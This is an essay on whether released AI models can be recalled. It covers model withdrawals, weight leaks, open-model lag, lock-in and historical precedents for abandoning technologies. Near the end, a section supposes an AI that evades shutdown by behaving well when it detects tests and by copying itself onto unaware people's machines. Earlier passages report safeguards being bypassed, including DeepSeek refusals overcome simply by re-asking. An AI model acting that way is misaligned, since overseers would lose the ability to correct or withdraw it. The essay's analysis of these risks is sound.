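Technology and Society's *Is the AI "Revolution" the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?* (2026) recalls several justified warnings about technology. Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring* (1962) described the damage pesticides were doing, and Ralph Nader's *Unsafe at Any Speed* (1965) did the same for badly designed cars. Congress passed a car safety law in 1966, and the United States banned most uses of the pesticide DDT in 1972. Cars became safer partly because people were alarmed, so safer cars are poor evidence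 that alarm is unnecessary.

The same article points out that people welcomed the World Wide Web enthusiastically in the 1990s, and that many now see it as a mixed blessing at best. Early fear and early enthusiasm are therefore both poor guides to how much harm a technology will do. People also hear so many warnings about technology that they may stop listening even to accurate ones.

Another reader of Transformer thinks people misjudge old technologies because they grew up with them. Someone born after the car was invented may regard traffic deaths as normal, although more than a million people die on the world's roads every year. When people say a technology turned out fine, the harm may have been small, or they may just have got used to it.

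Makrehchi argues that no past change was so sudden that institutions could not absorb it. One of his examples is the exchange of people, crops, animals and diseases between Europe and the Americas after 1492, whose effects he says states and markets absorbed. European states did absorb them, but the Aztec and Inca empires fell, and within about 150 years most of the people of the Americas had died, mainly of disease. The example shows survivorship bias, the mistake of drawing conclusions from the cases that survived a danger and overlooking those that did not.

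Survivorship bias is complete for human extinction, whether from nuclear war or another technology, because nobody would be left to record it. The list of inventions that humanity has survived would therefore look the same whether the danger had been small or large.

Even without this bias, the list is too short to be very reassuring. Suppose a historian finds 20 inventions as important as printing, none of which ended civilisation. By the rule from drug trials, the chance of disaster from each new one could still be as high as 3 in 20, or 15 percent. Adding more inventions would lower this limit, but the historian would soon have to include ones like the bicycle and the zip. Few people expected those to end civilisation, so their record is weak evidence about more powerful technologies.

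## Whether a released AI system can be recalled

AI companies regularly withdraw models, sometimes within hours, although many people assume that a released model is like a pamphlet, which a printer could not get back once readers had it. Recall becomes harder when other people have copies of the model's weights or know how to build a similar model, when rivals already offer something as good, or when customers depend on the model. Any of these obstacles can arise without the others.

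### Two hosted models that went away and came back

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5 in August 2025. GPT-4o had been ChatGPT's main model for more than a year, and so many paying customers wanted it back that OpenAI reversed the decision within 24 hours, according to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models*. The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) reports that only paying subscribers got it back, and that some people had grown attached to its flattering manner. Sam Altman promised "plenty of notice" before any future removal, according to ITPro's *OpenAI admits losing access to GPT-4o will feel frustrating for users*.

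OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT again on February 13, 2026, when only 0.1 percent of users still chose it. ChatGPT had hundreds of millions of users, so this was probably several hundred thousand people. Some of them tried to build their own versions, as Quiroz-Gutierrez reported in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (2026). But according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, the model remained available through the API, which other companies use to build OpenAI's models into their own software.

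OpenAI faced no technical obstacle to removing the model in 2025, but customers forced it to reverse the first removal. The second removal lasted mainly because almost all customers had moved to newer models.

Anthropic, by contrast, withdrew a model because of a US government order. On June 9, 2026, it released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, to a few trusted security organisations. The government then learned that researchers at Amazon had found a way round Fable's safeguards. On June 12, it barred Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to either model. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it cut off access for everyone.

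The US government's order to suspend access to Fable 5 arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time. The programmer Simon Willison ran a script that sent the model a greeting about once a minute, and he recorded the result in *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The model stopped answering at 9:59 p.m., less than five hours after the order arrived.

The suspension lasted 19 days, according to McCann's *Anthropic Restores Fable 5 and Mythos* (2026). Before Fable came back on July 1, Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and answers, to block the method Amazon had found. It worked in more than 99 percent of cases, but it also blocked harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. A company can therefore recall a hosted model, repair it and release it again, although the repaired version may be less convenient.

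The suspension probably didn't make anyone safer. Anthropic found that several less capable models could identify the same software flaws, and that every model it tested could produce the one demonstration of an attack. The company had an obvious interest in finding this. If it is right, the government cut off Fable's customers while criminals could still use other models to do the same things. But the episode shows that a government can have a leading hosted model switched off in an evening.

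Switching off a hosted model stops new uses but doesn't undo old ones. Any program that Fable wrote in its first three days kept running. Recall also depends on the company keeping the model's weights secure, because a stolen copy would still work after the official service stopped.

### Copies of the weights

Weights can spread quickly, as Meta, the owner of Facebook, found in 2023. That February it announced LLaMA, a family of language models, and offered the weights to researchers who applied for them. About a week later someone posted the files on 4chan, an anonymous message board, using a file-sharing system in which people who download a file also pass it on to others. Meta asked websites to remove copies and links, but this didn't delete the files already on people's computers. Within days a programmer had published software that ran the smallest LLaMA model on a laptop.

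Researchers at Stanford University then trained that model to follow instructions, for less than $600, and called the result Alpaca. They put a demonstration online but soon took it down, partly because of the cost and partly because Alpaca made things up. But their training data and code stayed public, and other people used them to build their own versions.

Nobody has traced a catastrophe to the LLaMA leak, and the models were weak by the standards of 2026. In July 2023 Meta released the next version, Llama 2, for almost anyone to download. The leak is good evidence that a developer can lose control of a model's weights, but it doesn't help much in predicting how much damage a more capable model would do.

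Later open models were released deliberately rather than leaked. In June 2026 the Chinese company Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.2 on Hugging Face under a licence that lets anyone use them, even for profit, according to *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost*. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reports that the model drew wide praise for matching models such as Claude Opus 4.8 at long tasks. At the time, the US government was still keeping Fable 5 off the market.

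The spread of GLM-5.2 helped at least one victim, Hugging Face, which used it to defend itself during the July breach, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. Hugging Face's head, Clem Delangue, thinks systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos, a critic in the same article, calls this overstated because a hospital can't change its tactics in a week the way a criminal gang can.

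Developers can train a model to refuse harmful requests, but once its weights are public, people can often remove this training easily, according to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber* by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models. Sometimes they don't need to remove it. When DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese open model, occasionally refused a hacking task, AISI's testers got past the refusal by asking again a few times.

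### The arithmetic of recalling copies

Suppose that 1,000 people hold a copy of a model, the developer asks all of them to delete it, and each independently does so with probability 0.99, which is far better than most product recalls achieve. On average, 10 copies would survive. The chance that none survives is 0.99^1000, or about 1 in 23,000. For an even chance of eliminating every copy, each holder's probability of failing to delete could be no more than about 1 in 1,400.

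| Holders | Expected surviving copies | Chance that no copy survives |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.03 | 97% |
| 10 | 0.1 | 90% |
| 100 | 1 | 37% |
| 1,000 | 10 | 0.004% |

Hosted models are easier to recall than open-weight models, largely because fewer parties have copies. The owner of a hosted model may share it with only a few cloud companies, all under contract, so a recall will probably reach every copy. Someone who publishes a model's weights usually doesn't know who has them.

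This calculation assumes that knowing one holder's decision doesn't help predict another's. Without that assumption, the expected number of surviving copies is still 10, but the chance that none survives could be anywhere from zero to 99 percent. Suppose all 1,000 copies sit in a program that can delete them with a single command, which works 99 percent of the time. Then there is a 99 percent chance that every copy is deleted and a 1 percent chance that all 1,000 remain.

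Holders also differ in how likely they are to comply with a recall. If 990 of 1,000 holders are universities and companies that always comply, and the other ten are criminals who never do, 99 percent of holders will delete their copies, but complete recall is impossible and any of the ten can upload the file again. People who keep a dangerous model are also more likely than the rest to misuse it, so a recall that removes 99 percent of copies will probably prevent much less than 99 percent of the misuse.

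A partial recall of an AI system is still worthwhile if each remaining copy does only a little harm, as with a faulty medicine. But if one copy is enough to help someone make a biological weapon, a recall that misses even one leaves that danger in place.

### Published methods

Even if a developer could delete every copy of a model, people would still know what they had learned from it. For example, engineers at Z.ai, which developed GLM-5.2, adapted a technique for saving computing power from DeepSeek, a competitor, though Z.ai did not disclose GLM-5.2's training data or the methods specific to that model. If DeepSeek withdrew all its models, Z.ai's would still use the technique.

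A model's answers can also remain in use after the model is shut down. The Stanford researchers used an OpenAI model to write 52,000 examples for training Alpaca. OpenAI shut that model down in January 2024, but people can still download the examples and train new models on them.

Keeping a method secret helps for a while. OpenAI released o1-preview, the first of its "thinking" models, in September 2024 without explaining its training method. Four months later DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model that reasoned in a similar way, and described its training in a paper. DeepSeek already knew from OpenAI's model that the approach worked and was worth trying, and a company can't withdraw that kind of information.

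### Rivals and the four-month lag

Withdrawing or withholding a model also achieves less if somebody else soon offers an equivalent. Epoch AI estimates that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones, whose weights are private, by about four months. It compares models using the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single score based on many tests. For each day from January 1 to May 28, it found the most recent date on which that day's best open model would have roughly matched the best model of any kind, then averaged the gaps. The lag grows to six months if the open model has to score strictly higher.

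Suppose a company is about to release a model more capable than all others, but decides on January 1 to withhold it. If open models lag by four months, one of similar ability would appear around the beginning of May. Withholding the model would give defenders those four months to repair the software flaws that such a model could find. AISI calls this kind of gap "preparation time".

The real figure could be longer or shorter. Rivals sometimes train their models on a leading model's answers, so withholding that model might slow them down too. But another company might release an equally capable hosted model within weeks, giving the public most of the ability sooner. Epoch notes that companies do not always release their most capable models, so the lag behind what they have built could be longer than the lag behind what they sell.

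Other estimates of the lag vary widely. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing* compares models on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems. It finds that an open model took more than a year to match GPT-4, and that DeepSeek-R1 did not fully catch up with o1-preview. AISI and Epoch AI have separately estimated the lag for hacking, and one of these estimates appears in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

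| What researchers compared | Lag of open models | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Ability on WeirdML, GPT-4 and Llama 3 | More than 12 months | *Is the gap between open and closed models growing* |
| General ability, January 2023 to October 2025 | About 3 months | Epoch AI |
| General ability, January to May 2026 | 4 months, or 6 on the stricter test | Epoch AI |
| Hacking, models released January to September 2025 | 6 to 10 months | AISI |
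| Hacking, models released up to June 2026 | 4 to 7 months | AISI |
| Hacking, October 2026 | 6 to 7 months | Epoch AI |

Public tests may make open models look better than they are, because developers can tune their models to do well on them. *How far behind are open models* compared public and private tests and concluded that public tests understate how far open models lag by almost half, which would turn four months into nearly eight. It also notes that private tests can make open models look worse than they are, because testers often use outside companies to host the models, and a poor host can lower a model's scores.

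The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open model at hacking when it came out, but still "significantly less capable than the strongest closed U.S. models". AISI warns that its own result does not predict how soon open models will match the large jump that two closed models made in April 2026.

The four-month lag is an average over five months, and it depends on some companies spending heavily on models and then giving them away, which they could stop doing. Meta, which once led in open models, released Muse Spark in April 2026 only as a hosted service. In August, Z.ai held back the weights of its next model, GLM-5.3, to finish safety work, as Abdullahi reports in *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. Only selected security partners could use the model at first, according to Axios'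 *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). But the delay was short, since Epoch was listing GLM-5.3 as the top open-weight model for hacking by mid-October.

### Dependence and lock-in

Customers can make a recall difficult even when a company controls every copy. In the 1980s, the economists Paul David and Brian Arthur described how this happens and called it lock-in. People who adopt a technology invest in skills and equipment that work with it, which makes it more attractive to the next person choosing. A small early lead can therefore become very hard to reverse, even if a better alternative appears. David's example was the QWERTY keyboard, which he thought had survived because typists had already learned it. The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis replied in 1990 that there was little good evidence of a better keyboard, so QWERTY may have survived because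 it was good enough.

Some of the same pressures apply to AI. In *Are GPT-4o-mini and other models retiring from Azure Foundry as well* (Patel, 2026), a customer asked on a Microsoft forum whether a model was about to be retired, because he needed to switch "before my prod [the live version of his product] goes down". One customer's question doesn't show how common the problem is, but a firm that has written its instructions for a particular model and tested the results has to redo much of that work when it switches to a new one.

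Most withdrawals so far have been fairly painless because customers could switch to another model. When Fable 5 stopped working in Willison's script, he got an error message with an instruction to use Opus 4.8. Recalling a single model is therefore quite easy, but these cases are little guide to what would happen if a government ordered companies to withdraw every model above a certain level of ability. Customers would then have no substitute of the same quality, and hospitals and banks that had reorganised their work around such models would have strong reasons to oppose the order.

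Customers can get round this dependence on a supplier by downloading an open model, but then the developer can't correct their copies.

### The Collingridge dilemma

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described a more general problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). When a technology is new, people can change it easily but don't yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, so much depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive.

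Vermeer illustrates the dilemma with the internet. A different design for the system that turns website names into numerical addresses might have made it harder for authoritarian governments to censor the web, but few people were thinking about censorship when the design was still easy to change. He does not conclude that governments should have kept more control, since they might have made other mistakes.

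The dilemma differs depending on how an AI model is released. The developer of an open-weight model gives up the ability to withdraw it on the day of release, when people know least about its effects. A hosted model can still be withdrawn, but this becomes harder as more customers rely on it. OpenAI learned how attached people were to GPT-4o only after withdrawing it.

Collingridge advised people facing this dilemma to prefer decisions they could correct later and to keep watching for signs that they had been wrong. A company can follow this advice by releasing a model in stages, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5. If it starts with ten trusted holders, a recall has a good chance of reaching all of them, and the company learns something about the model's effects before there are 1,000 holders. But harms that appear when millions of people use a model may never appear among a few careful partners,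 so staged release reduces the dilemma without removing it.

### When governments tried to contain encryption

The American attempt to contain encryption is probably the closest precedent for containing AI software. Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. Until the 1970s, it was almost entirely a government activity. Then publicly funded researchers invented public-key cryptography, which lets people communicate securely without first meeting to exchange a secret key. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, feared it would no longer be able to read them.

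The NSA tried and failed to stop the funding. It also warned the organisers of a scientific symposium that they would be breaking arms export rules, which led to bad press and hearings in Congress. In 1979 it began to discuss the problem with universities instead. Vermeer credits these talks with creating a consensus for some years that the government had a legitimate interest in reviewing some research.

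For the next two decades the government treated strong encryption as a munition. Companies could sell encryption abroad only if it was weak enough or they set aside a key for the authorities. In the early 1990s, the usual limit for easy export was a key length of 40 bits, which allows about 1.1 trillion keys. In 1995 a French student tried enough of them to break a message in about eight days. Each extra bit doubles the work, so a 128-bit key would have taken him about 300 trillion trillion times as long.

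Encryption software also got past the controls. In 1991 the American programmer Phil Zimmermann released a free encryption program called PGP, which soon spread abroad over the internet. Investigators pursued him for three years and then dropped the case. The export rules covered disks but not books, so in 1997 volunteers in Europe scanned printed copies of a later version's code into computers. By then banks and online shops needed strong encryption too. A 1996 National Academies report concluded that wider use of encryption would do more good than harm, and the government removed most of the controls within a few years.

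Vermeer calls this history a cautionary tale. The controls very likely limited the global spread of strong encryption, but the people the NSA worried about most could still get it. American software companies lost business to foreign ones. The policy also weakened security at home, because engineers had to build weak "export-grade" options into their products. Those options were still in place in 2015, when researchers found that attackers could trick many websites into using them.

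Whether the encryption controls failed depends on whom they were meant to stop. They slowed ordinary users, who used whatever encryption came with their software, but did little to stop determined ones. Similar rules for AI model weights might reduce casual misuse without stopping a hostile government. Encryption is also no guide to how much harm uncontained AI would do, because it turned out to protect far more people than it endangered.

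Vermeer compares encryption with nuclear technology, the internet and genetic engineering. Governments could control physical parts of the other three, such as uranium, cables and cell cultures, but encryption was mostly knowledge and software, which left them very little to control. He thinks secrecy and intellectual property law are useful but rarely work alone, and he warns policymakers against any plan that depends heavily on stopping the spread of software or model weights.

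Advanced AI is easier to control than encryption software but harder than uranium. A model's weights are as easy to copy as the encryption program PGP was, but PGP ran on any home computer, whereas the largest models need expensive hardware. Vermeer's warning would apply fully if people could build dangerous models on ordinary computers, because there would be no special equipment to control.

### What people can still limit after a release

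After a developer loses control of a model's weights, others can still make the model harder to use. Cloud companies can refuse to rent hardware to anyone trying to run thousands of copies of a dangerous model, but a single attack can be very cheap. AISI estimated that, at advertised prices, one long simulated attack on a company's network cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. At those rates, $1,000 would buy 21 attempts with the first or more than 800 with the second, which is less capable. Hardware limits also weaken over time. Epoch found in 2025 that models able to run on a consumer graphics card caught up with frontier models within a year.

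Websites can stop hosting a model's files. In August 2024 Runway deleted its page for Stable Diffusion 1.5, a popular image model, from Hugging Face. Programs that fetched the model from that page broke, but other people had copies and put them online. Removing a file from a large site makes it less convenient for everyone to get, but mainly stops people who don't know where else to look.

A developer can also stop issuing updates. The model will work as well as before, but it will fall behind newer ones, and most customers will switch to those. This doesn't stop someone who needs only what the old model can already do.

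When copies of a released model survive, it matters more to update the software they could attack. If a model can find flaws in a web browser, the browser's maker can repair them, which makes the surviving copies less dangerous. But the repairs have to reach users quickly. According to Epoch, GLM-5.3 took public security fixes for the Firefox browser that users had not yet received and turned them into working attacks for roughly $1,000 each.

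Finally, governments can make some uses of a model illegal, even if its licence allows them. A hospital or a bank would stop using a banned model almost at once, because it has lawyers and a reputation to protect. Criminals would keep using it, but they could no longer hide among lawful users, and some hosting companies would stop offering it. Governments have not always tried to restrict open models. The Next Web reports that the White House's voluntary framework for reviewing advanced models apparently does not cover open ones yet.

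### If the system resisted

Medicines and stolen copies of LLaMA do nothing to avoid a recall, but an AI system that tried to avoid being switched off would make all these measures harder to carry out. Such a system might behave well whenever it detected a test, so that nobody saw a reason to withdraw it, or make itself so useful that its owners kept putting the decision off. Its developers could still cut the power if they noticed the problem and the system ran nowhere else.

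A system that could also copy itself would be harder to recall. In the example with 1,000 holders, every holder knows about their copy and can choose to delete it. A self-copying system could run on the computers of people who didn't know it was there, and they couldn't delete it until somebody found it.

The number of copies would also keep changing. If defenders delete half of all the copies each week and each surviving copy makes one new one, the total never falls. If defenders delete 90 percent, each survivor has to make nine new copies to keep the total steady, which is much harder to do unnoticed.

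How easily defenders could find the copies would depend on the model's size. A large model slows down the computer it runs on and uses a lot of electricity, so a data centre's owner has a fair chance of noticing it. A smaller model on a home computer would be much easier to miss.

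## Technologies that were abandoned, banned or delayed

People who accept that a company can withdraw an AI model may still see little point in it, because they believe somebody will eventually build whatever can be built. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a careful version of this belief the technological completion conjecture in *The Future of Humanity* (Bostrom, 2009). It holds that unless scientific and technological work effectively stops, people will obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide.

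### The completion conjecture and the urn

Bostrom's conjecture claims less than the popular belief does. It covers capabilities rather than particular machines, so people might one day cross the Atlantic in three hours without building another Concorde. It sets no date and allows for capabilities that people obtain but never use. Bostrom says it could be false if a technology that is possible in principle proved too difficult however long people worked on it, or if people never got round to developing something they could have developed. He bases the conjecture on the idea that general progress eventually makes even a neglected technology so easy to develop that a tiny effort is enough.

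Historical cases can test the common belief that nobody can prevent, or even much delay, a technology that other people want. They can't refute the less common claim about what will happen eventually, because a ban that has lasted a century may fail in the next one.

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Bostrom compares inventing to drawing balls from a giant urn. White balls are beneficial inventions and grey ones are harmful or mixed. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Bostrom thinks people have avoided drawing one so far through luck rather than care. He also says nobody can put a ball back, because "We can invent but we cannot un-invent."

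Nick Bostrom illustrates a black ball by imagining that physicists had found a way to make a nuclear explosion with a sheet of glass, a piece of metal and a battery. A government could ban physics research and confiscate glass, but eventually somebody would work out the secret, and a few people would use it. In reality the materials for a bomb are hard to make, so nuclear weapons were a grey ball rather than a black one.

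Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that continued technological development will eventually produce at least one technology that devastates civilisation, unless the world leaves what he calls the semi-anarchic default condition. In that condition, the police can't reliably stop individuals from preparing mass destruction, nobody can reliably make governments cooperate, and people's motives vary so widely that a few would destroy civilisation even if it badly harmed them too. By devastation he means something at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of the world's population (about 1.2 billion people today) or the loss of more than half the world's output for over a decade. He considers it an open question whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

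Bostrom thinks restraint can be worthwhile, though people sometimes cite his urn as a reason not to bother with it. In his view, stopping all invention would be hopeless and itself catastrophic, but it can make sense to give up a particularly dangerous line of work, such as research on enriching uranium with lasers. That research might make nuclear power slightly cheaper and nuclear weapons much easier to build. Even if every possible technology is bound to arrive, he adds, people can try to develop protective technologies before the dangerous ones they protect against. So someone who firmly believes a technology is inevitable can still have a good reason to want it delayed.

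### Two collections of cases

Matthijs Maas, the legal scholar who listed 55 comparisons for AI, has also been compiling a list of technologies that people delayed, abandoned or never built. The list has about 160 candidates so far, and Maas says that many need much more research. *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), his introduction to the project, describes a few dozen of them.

Some technologies were delayed without anyone intending it. People had been weaving for about 5,000 years when the flying shuttle appeared in 1733, apparently because nobody had thought of it earlier. English investors ignored mechanised sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed Parliament had outlawed them. Useful inventions can arrive very late, but these cases tell us little about whether people can hold back a technology on purpose.

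Other technologies were given up deliberately. Edward Teller, the physicist who had raised the possibility that an atomic bomb could ignite the atmosphere, later proposed a bomb about 670,000 times as powerful as the one that destroyed Hiroshima, and nobody built it. Governments also abandoned most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes they started or considered. Maas thinks people underestimate how often this happens because they remember the weapons that armies built better than the ones that were never built.

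One objection to Maas's list is that many abandoned projects were simply bad ideas. In one of his cases, Project West Ford, the United States put hundreds of millions of copper needles into orbit in 1963 to reflect radio signals. Astronomers protested, but communications satellites were also about to do the job better. Maas accepts that some projects ended because of cost or doubts about feasibility, and others because of political infighting. He says that treaties, public opinion or concern about risks made the difference in "a few cases" out of the 160 he lists.

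AI Impacts, a research group co-founded by Katja Grace, tried to avoid the objection by using a narrower definition. Its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* looks for cases where someone could have expected to gain a lot from a technology but held back because of harm to other people. The researchers find candidates by brainstorming, asking around and searching the literature, then choose promising ones to study. Neither collection is a random sample, so they can show that restraint happens but not how often.

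By October 2023 the project had investigated three cases, listed in AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued*:

- Geoengineering, in this case spraying particles into the upper atmosphere to reflect sunlight and cool the planet. The researchers estimate that it could be worth $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year by the middle of the century.
- Nuclear power, which some countries have given up or made very expensive, at a cost of $1 billion to $10 billion and thousands of lives a year.
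- Human challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine. The estimated cost of not using them against COVID-19 was 100,000 to a million lives and at least $1 trillion.

AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* draws several lessons from these cases. Regulators tend to refuse approval because they are blamed if something they approve goes wrong but get little credit if it goes well. Blocking a technology's use also slows its improvement. For example, engineers learn to build power stations cheaply by building many of them. Scientists have particular influence early on, though it may not last. After the editor of a major climate journal broke the taboo on geoengineering research in 2006, the number of papers on the subject rose more than twentyfold in two years.

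The main weakness, which AI Impacts acknowledges, is that it is unclear who had an incentive to pursue these technologies. A vaccine that arrived a month earlier would have been very valuable to the world, but its manufacturer might have earned little more from it. The companies building AI, however, expect to keep much of the value they create, and by early 2023 Microsoft had invested $10 billion in OpenAI on that expectation.

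According to Matuschak's summary of *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Grace argues that people in AI regard slowing it down as impossible, or not even worth trying, without having thought about it enough. She doesn't claim it would be easy, but she finds it strange that people who hope to build something like a god are so unambitious when somebody suggests building it more slowly.

### Eight cases compared

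AI Impacts lists chlorofluorocarbons and chemical weapons as plausible cases but has not investigated them. The table includes these two, three of the cases above, and some others that people often bring up. The abandoned nuclear weapons programmes include Sweden's and South Africa's.

| Technology | Stage reached | Incentive to continue | What enforced the restraint | Duration | Reversal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
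| Chlorofluorocarbons | Worldwide use | Strong until substitutes appeared | Treaty, trade bans and aid | Since 1987 | Some illegal production in the 2010s |
| Chemical weapons | Use in war | Moderate | Treaties, inspectors and fear of retaliation | Since 1925 for use, 1997 for possession | Iraq and Syria, among others |
| Supersonic airliners | Passenger service | Weak | High costs and noise rules | Since 2003 | New aircraft in development |
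| Firearms in Japan | Use in war | Weak once the wars ended | Licences for gunsmiths | About 250 years, but only partial | Rapid after 1853 |
| Swedish bomb | Research and reactors | Moderate | Domestic politics, then a treaty | Since 1968 | None |
| South African bomb | Six finished bombs | Weak after the Cold War | Government decision, then inspectors | Since 1989 | None |
| American nuclear-powered cruise missile | Engine tested on the ground | Weak once ballistic missiles worked | Budget decision | Since 1964 | Russia says it flew one in 2025 |
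| Solar geoengineering | Small experiments | Large for the world, unclear for any one country | Scientists' disapproval and protests | Since 1974 | Research has grown since 2006 |

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are the strongest example of people giving up a profitable technology. Manufacturers worldwide used these gases in refrigerators, air conditioners and spray cans. In 1974 two chemists, Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, warned that CFCs could destroy the ozone layer, which blocks harmful ultraviolet light. British scientists reported a hole in the layer over Antarctica in 1985, and two years later governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol, which every country eventually joined. Members restricted trade in CFCs with countries outside the treaty and paid for poorer countries to switch. Chemical companies expected to sell the substitutes, which helped a great deal.

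Even the Montreal Protocol did not stop all CFC production. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one CFC had risen when they should have been falling, and they later traced much of the increase to eastern China. The emissions dropped soon afterwards. Because ozone damage builds up slowly, a few secret factories delayed the ozone layer's recovery only slightly, and governments had time to find them.

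Armies gave up chemical weapons in stages. Gas killed roughly 90,000 people in the First World War, and in 1925 governments agreed not to use it in war, although they could still keep it. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which came into force in 1997, also banned possession and, unlike the treaty on biological weapons, has inspectors. By 2023 its members had destroyed all their declared stocks, more than 70,000 tonnes. Restraint was probably easier because gas drifts in the wind and soldiers can wear masks. Syria used sarin, a nerve agent, in 2013 and again after it had joined the convention, but other governments did not rebuild their own stocks in response. A ban can therefore survive some cheating if each violation does limited harm and gives the violator no decisive advantage.

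Supersonic airliners best fit the objection about useless technologies. Congress stopped paying for an American one in 1971 after campaigns about noise, pollution and cost. Britain and France went ahead with Concorde, but only their national airlines flew it, using 14 aircraft in total, until 2003. The American ban on supersonic civil flights over land, in force from 1973, made Concorde less profitable to fly, but other airlines could still have flown it over the oceans and chose not to. In June 2025 President Trump ordered regulators to lift the ban, and at least one American company is trying to build a successor. If that aircraft makes money, supersonic travel will look delayed rather than abandoned.

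### Guns in Japan

Noel Perrin's *Giving Up the Gun* (1979) made Japan the most famous example of a society that gave up a technology. Portuguese traders brought guns to Japan in 1543, Japanese smiths quickly copied them, and by the end of the century armies were using tens of thousands. Then, according to Perrin, the country returned to the sword. From 1607 the Tokugawa government made gunsmiths seek permission for their orders, and it approved fewer over time. Perrin thought the warrior class disliked a weapon that let a farmer kill a swordsman from a distance. With nuclear weapons in mind, he offered the story as evidence that people can choose to do without a weapon.

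Historians of Japan have found many errors in this account. David Howell's *The Social Life of Firearms in Tokugawa Japan* (2009) describes a countryside full of guns, which farmers kept, often with official permission, to drive off boar and deer. Lords also kept guns in their armouries. The government restricted guns and watched for them on the roads into the capital, but did not eliminate them. Verfassungsblog nevertheless lists the case as a 250-year firearms ban.

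Peace is a simpler explanation for much of what Perrin noticed. Japan had almost no large battles after 1638, so it had little need for more guns or better ones. When American warships arrived in 1853 and made foreign attack a real possibility, Japanese lords started buying and making modern weapons within a few years. This history is better evidence that governments can neglect a weapon when they face no rival than that they can give one up despite having a rival.

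### Two governments that gave up the bomb

Sweden began studying nuclear weapons in 1945 and by the mid-1960s could probably have built one within a few years. The governing Social Democrats were divided, and the party's women's organisation campaigned against a bomb. Many officers came to think a bomb would take money from aircraft and tanks they needed more. Sweden was also close enough to NATO to hope for American help in a war. In 1968 it signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty and wound down what remained of the programme.

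South Africa went much further: it had built six bombs and started on a seventh when F. W. de Klerk became president in 1989 and ordered the programme to end. He told the public only in 1993, after technicians had taken the bombs apart and the country had joined the treaty. International inspectors then checked the records and found them consistent with his account. The threat from Soviet-backed forces in the region had faded. Some historians also suspect that the white minority government, which knew it would soon have to share power, did not want a black government to inherit the bombs.

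These are good examples of restraint by governments that could have continued, and South Africa's case shows that a government can reverse even a finished project. But neither government was racing a rival about to build the same thing, and both had come to think that a bomb would make them less secure. The engineers kept their knowledge, and South Africa kept the enriched uranium, so either country could start again.

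When one country abandons a weapon, another may still develop it. The United States ended its nuclear-powered cruise missile project in 1964, partly because ballistic missiles could do the job and partly because the engine would have scattered radioactive material along its route. In October 2025 Russia announced that it had flown a missile of this kind for 14,000 kilometres.

In most of these cases, people gave up the technology after the incentive had weakened or when a substitute was on the way. Verfassungsblog lists other conditions that helped, including a long, uncertain project with nothing to sell along the way, a single institution in charge, and public dislike. In 2022 Maas judged all of these absent or weaker for AI. The public has since become much less friendly to AI, but companies still earn money from each new model, and no single institution is in charge.

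### Whether people could forget how to build a bomb

Bostrom remarks that nobody can un-invent anything, but the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi questioned this idea in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995). Tacit knowledge is skill that people can't fully write down, such as how to ride a bicycle. MacKenzie and Spinardi interviewed dozens of current and former weapons designers, who told them that equations and computer programs only approximate what happens inside a bomb. Designers therefore relied on judgement, which they developed over years of working with experienced colleagues and comparing their predictions with the results of test explosions.

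Britain's experience suggests that written information alone did not make the bomb easy to build for countries that came later. Britain decided to build a bomb in January 1947 and took almost six years to test one, even though its chief designer, William Penney, had worked at Los Alamos during the war. The United States had taken a little over two years from the opening of the Los Alamos laboratory to its first test. Lack of skill explains at most part of the difference, because Britain also had less money and had to build reactors to make its plutonium.

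MacKenzie and Spinardi concluded that nuclear weapons could be partly uninvented. If every country stopped designing and testing them, the people with the skill would retire and die without training successors. A later generation would still have documents but would have to reinvent much of the craft. That would be easier than the first time, since everyone would know a bomb is possible.

The United States temporarily lost the ability to make a secret material, code-named Fogbank, that it had used in an old nuclear warhead. When engineers needed to replace the material, they found that the factory had closed, many of the staff had gone and the records were incomplete. They rebuilt the process, but the material still came out wrong. They eventually discovered that the original recipe had depended on an impurity that modern purification removed. The earlier workers had never known that the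 impurity was important.

There is also strong evidence on the other side. Between 1964 and 1967, the Livermore weapons laboratory asked three young physicists with no weapons experience to design a bomb from published sources, and their design was judged credible. They did not have to build it, so the experiment did not test the skills of machinists and chemists. But South Africa's bombs used a simple design, similar to the Hiroshima bomb's, that is much easier to work out. For a simple bomb, getting the scarce fissile material is probably a bigger obstacle than acquiring the skill.

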